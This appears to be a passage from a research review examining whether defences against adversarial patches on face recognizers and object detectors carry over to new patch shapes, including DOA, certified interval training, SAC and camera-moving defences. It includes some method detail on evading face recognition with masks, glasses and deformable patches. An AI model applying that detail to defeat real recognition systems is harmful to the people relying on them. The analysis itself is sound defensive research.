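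These results support shape transfer, but it is hard to judge how strongly. Wu and colleagues report them only as curves, without a table, and do not analyse how the three shapes compare. The triangle and the heart are also solid, compact shapes. On faces, the heart and the eyeglass frames each cover a smaller area than the training rectangle. Robustness to a heart extends robustness to a square only modestly, since most of the heart would fit inside the square and the rest of the face is unaltered in both cases. The group of triangles and a circle is a better test of transfer to broken-up regions, and the frames are a better test of transfer to thin ones.

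Wu and colleagues offer further DOA models on their code page, for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, as a baseline defence against "any patch attacks". Their experiments cover a much narrower range of attacks. On faces, they tested no region that was both irregular in outline and larger in area than the training rectangle, such as a printed face mask.

### Scattered pixels and whole images

The paper also tests DOA against two attacks that are outside its main subject but use regions that look nothing like a rectangle.

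The Jacobian-based saliency map attack limits only the number of pixels that change. It uses the network's gradients to estimate which pixels most influence the output and alters those, wherever they are, so the changed pixels can be scattered across the image. Wu and colleagues found that DOA made both the face and the sign classifier more robust to this attack than the undefended models. This is encouraging because scattered pixels are very different from a compact block. However, the attack picks its pixels greedily, a few at a time, and a stronger search might do more damage.

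The other attack changes every pixel slightly. Wu and colleagues ran it for 20 steps against DOA models trained with 50 PGD steps. On faces, when the attack could change each colour value by at most 4, the undefended network kept 1.7% accuracy and the DOA networks kept between 0.4% and 3.4%. With a limit of 8, all of them fell to 0%. They describe DOA as "largely unhelpful" here, explaining that it is designed for attackers who change only a small part of the scene, around 5%.

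That description fits the faces better than the signs. With a limit of 8, the undefended sign classifier kept 24.7% accuracy, while the four DOA models kept between 39.0% and 46.9%. Training on small rectangles with unrestricted colours gave the sign classifier some protection against faint changes across the whole image, but gave the face recognizer none. What a network learns from the rectangles can therefore vary from one recognizer to another, even with the same training method. The two kinds of model differ in image size, number of classes and architecture, and the experiment does not show which of these is responsible.

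## Does the protection hold on other face recognizers?

Later tests found much less protection than the first ones. On VGGFace, DOA still worked against frames and stickers when the network had to distinguish 100 people instead of ten, but it failed against face masks. It worked less well against frames and stickers on FaceNet, and gave almost no protection against frames on the small network MobileFaceNet. The unfamiliar shapes explain only part of this, because MobileFaceNet also did badly against rectangles.

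### Five recognizers retrained with DOA

Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who helped develop DOA, tested it on more networks with several colleagues in 2021. They used VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace that differ in depth. Each began as a published open-set recognizer. The researchers added a final layer with one output for each of 100 people, trained it on 150 photographs per person, and then retrained it with DOA. They tested on one photograph of each person, so each photograph counts for one percentage point.

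The white-box dodging attacks used eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks, and each ran for 200 steps. Before the retraining, nearly all of them succeeded on all five networks.

DOA protected different networks against different attacks. VGGFace kept more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers, but face masks succeeded on more than 70% of the photographs. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of face masks from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against frames and stickers. Face masks also succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three ArcFace networks. Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on the architecture and does not carry over from one kind of attack to others.

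The attack success rate counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the network would have made without an attack, and Tong and colleagues do not report how well the retrained networks recognize clean photographs. Such mistakes could considerably inflate the success rates for the ArcFace networks. They are less of a concern for FaceNet, which still recognizes 76% of the faces after the face-mask attack. That attack starts from the unaltered photograph, so the retrained FaceNet probably recognizes at least as many faces without it. DOA therefore did not simply ruin FaceNet's ability to recognize faces, and the network's weakness against frames and stickers needs another explanation.

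### Painting a face mask with 128 colours

The face-mask attack differs from the training rectangles in more than shape. Tong and colleagues describe the procedure in their appendix. The software enlarges the attacker's 16 × 8 colour grid to 160 × 80 pixels, so that each colour fills a block of about 10 × 10 pixels. It then cuts this rectangle into left and right halves and applies a perspective transformation to each, moving its four corners to where a face mask would sit. After adding the result to the photograph, the attacker calculates how changing each of the 128 colours would affect the loss, adjusts them all by a small step, and repeats the process.

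Before it is bent, the rectangle covers 12,800 of the image's 50,176 pixels (25.5%), which is two and a half times the area of the rectangles Wu and colleagues used for training. However, the attacker controls far fewer numbers than with the other two objects. Each colour has three components, so the whole pattern consists of 384 numbers. The stickers cover about 20% of the image, but their pattern has about 30,000 numbers because the attacker can set every pixel separately.

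A face mask is larger than the training rectangles, always covers the same part of the face and has a coarser pattern. When a DOA network fails against a mask, the cause could be any of these differences or the mask's shape.

The coarse pattern does not hinder the attacker, at least on undefended networks. Tong and colleagues also made the task harder by requiring one pattern to work on a batch of 20 different people. Face masks still succeeded on 56% to 91% of the photographs, depending on the network, compared with 2% to 62% for frames and 0% to 61% for stickers. Tong and colleagues did not test a plain face mask, so part of the difference may come from hiding the lower face.

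### VGGFace and FaceNet have opposite weaknesses

DOA leaves VGGFace and FaceNet weak against different objects, so the shape or area of the attack region alone does not decide the outcome. A test on one architecture is also a poor guide to another. The first tests of DOA on faces all used VGGFace, so their results may not hold for other networks.

In the test with one pattern for 20 people, face masks fooled the undefended FaceNet 91% of the time, compared with 62% for eyeglass frames and 61% for stickers. Retraining with DOA made face masks the least effective of the three attacks.

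One possible reason is that the retrained FaceNet learned to cope better with coarse patterns than with fine ones. The simulation may also have helped, because its formula, as written, adds the attacker's colours to the photograph instead of replacing it. A single colour covers about 100 pixels and cannot cancel the detail underneath, so traces of the mouth and chin that a real face mask would hide may remain visible where the colours do not reach pure black or white.

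The attack may also have missed a better pattern, because adversarial training sometimes produces a network whose gradients lead the attacker to a poor one. Tong and colleagues report only the 200-step result, without a longer attack or restarts. Until somebody tries these, the 24% is best read as a lower limit on what an attacker with a face mask could achieve.

The stickers are the most informative of the three objects for shape transfer because they are rectangles. The retrained FaceNet was still weak against them, and an unfamiliar outline cannot be the reason. If the forehead and cheek stickers are about the same size, each covers less than 7% of the image, compared with 10% for the rectangle in the original training. The network may have had trouble with three rectangles at once, but DOA protected VGGFace against the same three stickers, so it can work against several regions.

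### Area could account for the VGGFace results

On VGGFace, the size of the attack region predicts the outcome quite well. Wu and colleagues tested their ten-person VGGFace models against square patches of increasing size and used the same pattern on many photographs. The table below shows the percentage of faces the models classified correctly.

| Share of the image the patch covers | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
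|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| DOA, 100 × 50, exhaustive search | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| DOA, 100 × 50, gradient search | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 24.6 |
| DOA, 70 × 70, exhaustive search | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| DOA, 70 × 70, gradient search | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

DOA works very well against square patches that cover up to 15% of the image. Between 20% and 25%, accuracy drops sharply, even for the two models trained on squares, and the best of the four models classifies only 44.1% of the faces correctly. The decline was gradual on road signs, so the sudden drop seems to be specific to faces. A 25% patch is 112 pixels on a side, half the width and height of the image, and can cover the eyes, nose and mouth together.

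These figures are close to the later results for VGGFace. The stickers cover about 20% of the image and left the model's accuracy above 70%, within the range of 57.5% to 92.2% for square patches of that size. The face masks cover about 25% and reduced accuracy to below 30%, while Wu and colleagues measured 24.2% to 44.1% for patches of that size. A reader could have guessed both results from the area covered, without knowing the shape.

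The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues placed their patches at random and used the same pattern on many faces, whereas Tong and colleagues optimised a pattern for each photograph and always put it in the same place. Area also clearly does not explain the results for FaceNet, which resisted the largest of the three objects best. Still, VGGFace's failure against face masks is weak evidence against shape transfer, because a square of the same size would probably have defeated it too.

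### Almost no protection on MobileFaceNet

The worst results for DOA come from *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a different defence and compares it with DOA, among others. The paper's recognizer was MobileFaceNet, a compact network designed for phones, trained to tell apart 100 people in images of 112 × 112 pixels.

They attacked the network with glasses, stickers and a respirator, which covers roughly the same part of the face as a face mask. They also used random rectangles, and freeform regions made by keeping the brightest parts of smooth random noise. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the network still assigned to the right person.

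| | Clean | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | Freeform regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, dodging | 89.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 14.12 | 5.51 |
| DOA, dodging | 80.07 | 3.15 | 24.58 | 1.20 | 30.77 | 12.47 |
| DOA, impersonation | 80.07 | 29.21 | 63.73 | 16.35 | 50.15 | 22.59 |

DOA lowered clean accuracy by nine points. It raised accuracy by about 25 points against stickers, but by only three against glasses and one against the respirator.

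The network did better against impersonation, as expected, since the attacker has to make it name a particular person. The figures count photographs that the network still recognizes correctly, so the remaining 70.79% in the glasses test include people it mistook for somebody other than the target, as well as mistakes it would have made anyway. Liu and colleagues give no figures for impersonation attacks on the undefended network, so their results don't show how much of this robustness came from DOA.

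Accuracy was also low under other attack methods. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three that they describe as stronger than ordinary PGD. Against DOA, these methods were weaker than PGD, and accuracy rose for every kind of region, but only to at most 13.34% with glasses and 42.55% with random rectangles. Two of the three methods vary the image during the attack so that the pattern will also work on other networks, which does not help an attacker who already has full access to the target.

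The adversarial colours misled the DOA network even though the photographs still showed enough of the face to identify most people. When Liu and colleagues blanked out the region covered by the glasses, an ordinary MobileFaceNet without DOA still recognized 64.23% of the people. It recognized 79.27% when they blanked out the random rectangles instead.

### The network failed on rectangles as well

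The glasses and the respirator defeated the network, which had trained on rectangles, but it also misclassified more than two thirds of the photographs with adversarial rectangles. Because the network was largely not robust to the shape it trained on, these results can't show whether such robustness carries over to other shapes.

The figures show some sign of a shape effect, since DOA raised accuracy by 16.7 points against random rectangles but by only 7.0 points against freeform regions. However, the undefended network also did worse against the freeform regions, so these may have been larger or reached more of the face. Liu and colleagues do not give the area of any of their test regions, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of shape.

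The rectangles may not have resembled the ones used in training. Liu and colleagues discuss attacks with several holes and test other defences against different numbers of holes, which suggests that some of the random regions contained more than one rectangle. Some rectangles were probably also small, since the undefended network withstood 14.12% of the rectangle attacks but almost none of the sticker attacks.

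Neither Tong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report the direct check of attacking each retrained network with ROA, using a rectangle of exactly the size it had trained on. High accuracy against that rectangle and low accuracy against glasses of equal area would be strong evidence against shape transfer. Low accuracy against both would show only that the training had not worked.

### What changed between the tests

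The three sets of experiments differ in almost every setting that might matter.

| | First tests (VGGFace) | Five recognizers | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to tell apart | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 470 | 100 | 20% of the data |
| Image size | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112 |
| Largest colour change in the attack | whole range | whole range | 77 of 255 |
| Attack steps | up to 300 | 200 | 100 |
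| Area of the frames | 6.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Area of the training rectangle | 10% | not reported | not reported |
| Clean accuracy after DOA | 97.4–98.7% | not reported | 80.07% |

The larger number of people does not explain the worst results, because VGGFace, with 100 people to distinguish, still kept more than 70% accuracy against frames. Accuracy may have fallen somewhat from about 86% in the first tests, but MobileFaceNet, also with 100 people, had only 3.15%.

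The strength of the attack does not seem to explain the gap either. Liu and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 30% of the full range and stopped after 100 steps, so an attacker with the full range and more steps could do everything theirs could, and more. MobileFaceNet did worst even though it faced what should have been the easiest of the three attacks.

How the attacks search for a pattern may have mattered more than these limits. In the frame attack that Wu and colleagues used, only the colour value with the largest gradient moves by the full 20 levels in a step, and values with small gradients hardly move. Liu and colleagues moved every value by the same amount in each step, a little under 2 levels, which allows finer adjustments and still reaches the limit within 43 steps. The original attack may therefore have missed some damaging patterns. Running the newer attack on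 the original VGGFace models would be a worthwhile test.

The smaller colour range could have hurt DOA in another way. The training rectangles can end up with colours that look nothing like skin, so the network may learn to ignore any block that looks out of place. The patterns on MobileFaceNet started from the photograph itself and stayed fairly close to it, so the network may not have ignored them. This explanation fits the finding that DOA gave face recognizers no protection against faint changes to the whole image, but nobody has tested it directly.

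The remaining possible causes are the network and how it was trained. Tong and colleagues attacked five recognizers in the same way and got very different results, so the network matters. Architecture may not be the only cause, though, because VGGFace, FaceNet and ArcFace had also been trained on different sets of photographs before the retraining. The three ArcFace networks shared a training set, and making them deeper was not enough to protect them from face masks. MobileFaceNet, which was built for phones, may be too small. Madry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training does.

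Poor training settings are just as plausible. Wu and colleagues chose theirs for VGGFace, where DOA lowered clean accuracy by at most about 1.5 points. On MobileFaceNet the drop was 9.4 points, which suggests that the training went less smoothly. Liu and colleagues do not report the rectangle size, search method, number of PGD steps or training length. The size alone could make a large difference, because a 70 × 70 rectangle covers 9.8% of the original images but 39% of a 112 × 112 image. Reusing the published size without rescaling it would have made the task far harder than the one Wu and colleagues designed, but whether Liu and colleagues did this is unknown.

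Tong and colleagues also omit these settings for their five networks. Two of the researchers had worked on DOA itself, so they are less likely to have made a basic mistake in applying it, but settings that suit VGGFace may still have been wrong for FaceNet or ArcFace.

The face results show that DOA is unreliable outside the network for which it was developed. They are much less informative about shape, because no test compares a rectangle with another shape of the same area, in the same position, on a network known to withstand the rectangle. Both later papers also applied DOA only to closed-set recognizers, while most real systems are open-set.

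### Why newer benchmarks do not settle the question

Patches fit badly into large benchmarks, which might otherwise provide better evidence. *RobFR* (2020), a broad comparison of attacks and defences for face recognition, concentrates on small changes to the whole image. It leaves patches out on the grounds that their effect varies with position, shape and scale from one photograph to the next, which makes a fair comparison difficult. These properties also matter most for shape transfer.

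*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a more recent competition, in which several teams hardened open-set recognizers against attack. The organisers tested them with black-box attacks computed on a substitute ArcFace network. Among the local attacks, one added adversarial noise in small patches and another drew a grid of black lines across the face. None of the attacks used eyeglass frames, stickers or face masks, and no team used DOA.

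The grid is about as far from a compact block as a region can be, and its colours are not optimised. Yet when the aim was to prevent recognition, it caused the winning system to fail on 71.09% of the attacked pairs, compared with 40.63% for the patches of adversarial noise. Thin shapes that cross the whole face may thus be a serious problem even for a recognizer that handles local patches fairly well. But the organisers did not disclose how much of the face either attack covered, so the difference could come from the area covered.

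One team used adversarial training, with ordinary PGD, and finished last. That result is weak evidence about the method, because the team's system could barely recognize clean faces. Tremoço and colleagues measure recognition with the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a system rejects genuine pairs as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50%. The PGD-trained system scored 39.24% on clean photographs, compared with 4.11% for the winner, which blurred each image slightly before recognition.

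## What happens when the shape changes and the area does not?

In the face tests, a new shape usually also covered a larger region, appeared in another position or involved a different attack, so a failure could have several causes. Three groups of researchers ruled out size as a cause by giving every shape the same number of pixels. They trained on squares or rectangles and tested on diamonds, discs, ellipses, triangles and straight lines.

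Fixing the area also makes robustness to a new shape more informative. The only 25-pixel shape that fits inside a 5 × 5 square is the square itself, so a square attacker cannot reproduce a 25-pixel diamond or line. Any robustness to these shapes must therefore come from what the network has learned.

### Limits on what a square patch can do

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers against square patches without running an attack. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates how much a patch could change each number inside the network, which takes four steps when the patch's position is known.

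1. Every pixel inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, because the attacker can choose any colour. Every pixel outside keeps its true value, an interval of zero width.
2. Each linear layer, with weights W and offsets b, turns these intervals into new ones. If c stands for the midpoints and r for the half-widths, the new midpoints are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
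3. An activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, acts on the two ends of each interval separately.
4. At the output, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, no pattern in that position can change the answer.

The calculation is then repeated at the next position. A 5 × 5 patch can occupy (32 − 5 + 1)² = 784 positions on a 32 × 32 image, and the image counts towards certified accuracy only if it passes at all of them.

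Chiang and colleagues also train with these bounds, adjusting the weights so that the correct class scores highest even in the worst case. Covering every position during training would have taken about 15 days for their largest network. They used 20 random positions instead, which took about 15 hours.

Interval training is the closest of the three systems to DOA. In both, a single network trained on worst-case rectangles or squares processes the whole image, including the patch. DOA lowers the loss on the strongest attack it can find, while interval training lowers an upper bound on the loss from any attack.

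Testing another shape only requires changing which pixels start with the full interval. The test uses no attack, so a weak attack cannot inflate the result.

### Diamonds, rectangles and lines

Chiang and colleagues tested their square-trained networks on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Shape of the patch | MNIST, 4 pixels | MNIST, 16 pixels | MNIST, 25 pixels | CIFAR-10, 4 pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | CIFAR-10, 25 pixels |
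|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (used in training) | 91.6 | 69.4 | 59.7 | 50.8 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| Parallelogram | 92.3 | 70.2 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 36.3 | 30.7 |
| Diamond | 91.6 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 35.7 | 30.1 |
| Rectangle | – | 55.4 | 50.9 | – | 29.0 | 25.1 |
| Line | 92.5 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 46.1 | 32.1 | 29.0 |

They conclude that certified accuracy carries over "surprisingly well" to other shapes, with losses of no more than 5 points in most cases on MNIST and no more than 6 on CIFAR-10. This is a fair description for diamonds and parallelograms, where the largest loss is 6.1 points and several differences are close to zero, but it is too generous for the other two shapes. On MNIST, accuracy falls by more than 5 points in five of the eleven comparisons with the square, and on CIFAR-10 it falls by 7.9 points for the 16-pixel rectangle.

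The 25-pixel line gives the most striking result, lowering certified accuracy by 27.3 points on MNIST but by only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Averaging the two would hide that shape transfer largely failed on MNIST and nearly succeeded on CIFAR-10.

The rectangles are a less exact comparison. Apart from the square and the line, no rectangle with whole-pixel sides has exactly 25 pixels, so some of the rectangles tested were slightly larger than the square. Chiang and colleagues also tried several widths and lengths and reported the worst result. Both choices lower the figures for rectangles, which may be why those figures are worse than the ones for lines on CIFAR-10.

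### Why lines did so much damage on MNIST

Chiang and colleagues attribute the losses on lines mainly to the line's smaller overlap with the square. The overlap is smaller on both datasets, so it can't explain why the losses differ between them. Length alone can't explain the difference either, because as the line grows from 4 to 25 pixels, the loss rises from zero to 27.3 points on MNIST but falls from 4.7 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

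This may be due to the images. A handwritten digit consists of a few thin strokes, and a 25-pixel line crosses almost the entire image. The line can cut through several strokes or add one, which sometimes turns one digit into another. A one-pixel-wide line across a photograph of a ship or a horse hides very little of it.

The networks also differ. The MNIST figures match those of a small four-layer network trained on every position of the square, while the CIFAR-10 figures match those of a much larger network trained on 20 random positions. Nobody has swapped the two methods to see whether the difference in results comes from the data or the network.

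The small loss on CIFAR-10 is also less impressive than it looks, because the network classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly. These classifiers are weak by later standards. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 credited a successor method with higher certified robustness and higher clean accuracy. More recently, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues) based a guarantee on covering the patch.

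Certified accuracy is also only a lower limit, because a network may withstand every possible line on an image even when the interval calculation can't prove it. When Chiang and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack with 5 × 5 squares, the networks' accuracy on each dataset was about four percentage points higher than the bounds guaranteed. The gap could be wider for lines, because training tightened the intervals for squares only, and a long line touches more of a network's small input windows than a square does. So although only 32.4% of digits were certified against lines, an attacker using a line would not necessarily succeed on the other 67.6%.

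A more basic problem is that lines may be harder to defend against than squares. If a network trained on 25-pixel lines also reached only about 32% on them, the mismatch in shape would not explain the square-trained network's low score. Chiang and colleagues did not train on lines, so we can't tell from their table whether the defense failed to transfer or lines are just harder.

### Covering every arrangement of pixels

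Chiang and colleagues also tried a defence that does not depend on shape. The attacker may change any k pixels, whether they form a square, a line or scattered dots. Only the calculation for the first layer changes. For each unit in that layer, the attacker can raise or lower its value by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring their signs, wherever the k pixels are.

Protecting against every arrangement of four pixels (k = 4), rather than only 2 × 2 squares, lowered certified accuracy slightly on MNIST digits and somewhat more on CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, a simple fully connected network reached 90.8% with k = 4, compared with about 91.5% for the same kind of network trained and tested on 2 × 2 squares. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 31.2% and 35.5%.

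Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, did worse, reaching 75.9% on MNIST. Chiang and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they considered areas of at most ten pixels, less than half the area of the line that did the most damage. Eyeglass frames on a 224 × 224 face image cover more than 3,000 pixels.

### Finding the patch and completing it to a square

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) leaves the recognizer unchanged and removes the patch before the image reaches the recognizer. The system, SAC, was designed for object detectors. A separate network, the segmenter, marks the pixels that seem to belong to an adversarial patch. A second step extends the marked area to full squares, which SAC then paints black.

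The segmenter was first trained on 100 × 100 adversarial squares, then adversarially trained on squares designed to evade it. An attacker may still be able to hide part of a patch from the segmenter, and the completion step is meant to recover that part.

The completion step compares the marked pixels with every square of certain sizes at every position. If A pixels are marked in total and o of them lie inside a square of side s, the mismatch is

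(s² + A − 2o) / s²

The mismatch is the number of pixels on which the square and the marked area disagree, divided by the area of the square. SAC blackens every square whose mismatch is at most a tolerance γ, which starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.37, 0.56 and so on, always staying below 1, until at least one square qualifies. If the real patch is a square of one of the sizes SAC tries and the segmenter's errors cover at most a fraction γ of its area, SAC is certain to cover the whole patch.

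The table shows how much each part contributes under adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises against the whole system and not just the detector. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. COCO contains everyday photographs, and xView contains overhead images.

| | COCO, 75 × 75 | COCO, 100 × 100 | COCO, 125 × 125 | xView, 50 × 50 | xView, 75 × 75 | xView, 100 × 100 |
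|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter, ordinary training | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With completion to squares | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

Without an attack, the detectors scored 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView, with or without SAC. Adversarially training the detector itself did much worse than SAC, raising the score against 100 × 100 patches on COCO only from 14.4 to 18.6.

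Liu, Levine and colleagues then changed the patch to a rectangle, circle, diamond, triangle or ellipse while keeping its number of pixels roughly constant. Because the completed squares might miss the corners of these shapes, they also blackened the pixels that the segmenter had originally marked. They report strong robustness against all five shapes, but show the scores under adaptive attack only as curves.

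This result is less surprising given the table. On COCO, completion adds at most 3.5 points even for squares, so SAC can lose only a little when a patch is not square. Most of the protection comes from the segmenter, which marks individual pixels and can in principle follow any outline. Completion adds up to 6.7 points on xView, so non-square patches are a harder test there.

All five shapes are also single solid pieces. The test includes no thin lines, outlines with holes, or groups of separate stickers.

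### A camera that moves around the object

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a system that views a face or car from several angles. After each view, one network updates its estimate of what the object is and another chooses how to turn the camera. A pattern that fools the system from the front may be less effective from the side.

The system was trained on rectangles filled with random colours rather than adversarial patterns. Training on such patches gave Rao and colleagues' classifier almost no protection, so the extra views probably protect this system more than the training patches do.

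Wu, Yang and colleagues tested the shapes on computer-generated cars, with patches that covered 4% of the image. Each cell of the table gives the detector's mean average precision under PGD, PGD with momentum, and PGD with a smoothed gradient.

| Shape of the patch | No defence | SAC | Embodied Active Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.4 | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| Rectangle | 49.5 / 48.8 / 50.2 | 49.9 / 47.9 / 48.5 | 64.1 / 58.8 / 67.9 |
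| Ellipse | 56.4 / 55.9 / 56.8 | 52.9 / 51.9 / 52.7 | 70.8 / 67.3 / 72.8 |
| Diamond | 58.9 / 59.0 / 59.7 | 57.3 / 56.2 / 56.6 | 71.5 / 69.6 / 74.1 |

The moving system scores higher against ellipses and diamonds than against the rectangles it trained on. Wu, Yang and colleagues read these results as exceptional generalisation to unfamiliar shapes, but the undefended detector also scores higher against ellipses and diamonds, so the diamond was a weaker attack than a rectangle of the same area.

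The moving system's advantage is also almost as large without any attack, at 12.5 points. Averaged over the three attacks, rectangles lowered its score by 12.3 points and the undefended detector's by 13.9. Ellipses lowered them by 5.6 and 7.0 points respectively, and diamonds lowered both by 4.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the car from more angles, so the test is weak evidence on whether protection against one shape carries over to others.

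SAC did no better than an undefended detector against rectangles, and worse against ellipses and diamonds. Wu, Yang and colleagues used a segmenter trained on other images, so it may have missed many of the patches. Because SAC failed even on rectangles, its lower scores on the other shapes are not good evidence against transfer between shapes.

Both systems are evidence about components trained on squares or rectangles, not about DOA-trained classifiers. SAC tries to find and remove the patch, and the moving camera looks around it, whereas a DOA classifier must classify a single image correctly with the adversarial pattern still in view.

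Wu, Yang and colleagues included DOA in a separate test with eyeglasses that covered 8% of the image. This is one of the few tests of DOA on an open-set recognizer, and DOA performed badly. Dodging succeeded on 67.4% to 95.5% of photograph pairs, depending on the attack, and impersonation on 89.9% to 96.6%.

However, the training attack was very weak. It took ten steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, so no colour value could change by more than 20 levels. The original DOA allowed much larger changes. The poor result may only show that these training rectangles were hardly adversarial.

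### SAC fails on glasses and freeform regions

SAC has a much clearer weakness on faces. In the comparison where DOA kept only 3.15% accuracy against glasses, Liu, Shen and colleagues also tested SAC with the face recognizer MobileFaceNet. The recognizer had been trained on faces with blank rectangles over them so that it could cope with the black areas SAC leaves behind. The table shows the percentage of photographs it identified correctly under dodging attacks.

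| | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | Freeform regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attack region blanked out | 88.70 | 90.83 | 83.08 | 90.82 | 71.93 |
| SAC | 30.76 | 90.66 | 79.24 | 88.98 | 21.83 |
| SAC, adaptive attack | 14.42 | 88.88 | 69.83 | 85.37 | 26.29 |

On stickers, SAC did almost as well as a defender who knows exactly which pixels the attacker changed. It fell 58 points short of that defender on glasses and 50 points short on freeform regions. The recognizer still identified 88.70% of people when only the area of the glasses was blank, so the glasses did not hide too much of the face.

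Liu, Shen and colleagues did not hold the area constant, but area is unlikely to explain why SAC handled the respirator far better than the glasses. With the exact region blanked out, the respirator hid more useful information than the glasses did.

The pattern was much the same on three other recognizers, including one built on a transformer, a different type of network. SAC's accuracy was 91% to 94% against stickers, 12% to 25% against glasses and 21% to 25% against freeform regions. SAC's segmenter is separate from the recognizer, and its weaknesses stay the same when the recognizer changes, unlike DOA's.

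SAC failed almost completely against glasses and freeform regions on five open-set recognizers. With the threshold set to accept one false match in a thousand, the recognizers accepted at least 97% of genuine pairs when the attacker used stickers, but at most 6.46% with glasses and 0.20% with freeform regions.

### Why completion suits discs but not spectacles

The mismatch formula explains much of this. A square can have a mismatch below 1 only if it contains more than half of the marked pixels. This is easy for a compact shape, but may be impossible for a long one or for several separate pieces.

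Suppose the segmenter works perfectly and marks exactly 10,000 pixels. On COCO, Liu, Levine and colleagues allow squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. The formula gives the following results for these sizes.

| Shape of the marked area | Smallest mismatch with an allowed square | What completion does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 square | 0 | covers it with a small margin |
| Disc | 0.18 | covers it with a wide margin |
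| Square standing on one corner | 0.34 | covers most or all of it |
| 200 × 50 strip | 0.84 | blackens about 200 × 200 pixels |
| 400 × 25 strip | 1.24 | adds nothing |

No square matches the 200 × 50 strip until γ reaches about 0.85. By then, many 125 × 125 squares match, some extending far above the strip and others far below it, and together they cover four times its area. The extra blacked-out area may hide nothing important in a street scene, but on a face with glasses it can hide everything from the forehead to the mouth.

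With the 400 × 25 strip, completion never starts, so SAC has only the segmenter's original marks. The same happens with two equal stickers too far apart for one square to cover more than half of their combined area. In both cases, any part of the pattern that the attacker has made the segmenter miss stays unmarked. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that SAC works poorly on several separate regions unless it is given their number in advance, which a real defender would not know.

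The glasses test by Wu, Yang and colleagues gives more direct evidence of the damage. They compared SAC with PatchZero, which removes the marked pixels without completing them to squares, and used the same segmenter for both. Under a momentum-based attack that targeted only the recognizer, dodging succeeded 73.5% of the time against SAC and 6.9% against PatchZero. Impersonation succeeded 6.1% of the time against SAC and 4.1% against PatchZero. We would expect this if SAC hides too much of the face, because a person whose eyes and nose are blacked out is hard to recognize as anyone. Wu, Yang and colleagues saw SAC hide this much of the face in their example images.

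Completion still helps in some cases. With a segmenter trained on patches of random noise, attacks on the whole system succeeded at dodging 65.2% of the time against SAC and 88.9% against PatchZero. When the segmenter was trained on adversarial patches instead, PatchZero did better, with a dodging rate of 69.4% compared with 85.0% for SAC.

Liu, Shen and colleagues also trained a segmenter on rectangles and used it without the completion step. With a recognizer trained to tolerate freeform blanks, accuracy against freeform regions was at least 65.87%, compared with 24.09% for SAC with the same recognizer. The two segmenters differ in other ways too, but the large gap suggests that a segmenter trained on rectangles can still find irregular shapes. Most of SAC's lost accuracy on those shapes probably comes from its completion step, which turns the regions it marks into squares.

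## How much can an attacker gain by choosing the shape?

The tests so far used shapes that researchers had picked in advance, such as a diamond, a heart or a pair of glasses. An attacker can also tailor the outline, as well as the colours, to the network under attack. When the attacker can choose any colours, a better outline usually raises the success rate by only a few percentage points. When the patch has a single plain colour, a better outline can turn an attack that fails on almost every image into one that succeeds on most of them.

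### Rays, triangles and a movable outline

PGD relies on calculating how a small change would affect the loss. Colours can change by small amounts, but a pixel is either inside the attack region or outside it, so PGD can't directly optimise the region's shape. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) solve this problem in *Shape Matters* with their Deformable Adversarial Patch method.

The outline starts as a circle. From its centre O, 36 rays run outwards at equal angles, and straight lines between their ends form the boundary. Each pair of neighbouring rays makes a triangle OAB. To decide whether a pixel C belongs to the region, the method extends the line from O through C until it meets AB at a point D. The pixel is inside if C is closer to O than D is. A smooth function replaces this yes-or-no answer:

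M(C) = ½ [1 + tanh(−100 (|OC|/|OD| − 1))]

M(C) is 0.98 when C lies 2% short of the boundary, 0.5 on the boundary, and 0.02 when C lies 2% beyond it. Changing a ray's length moves D, so the attacker can calculate how lengthening each ray would affect the loss.

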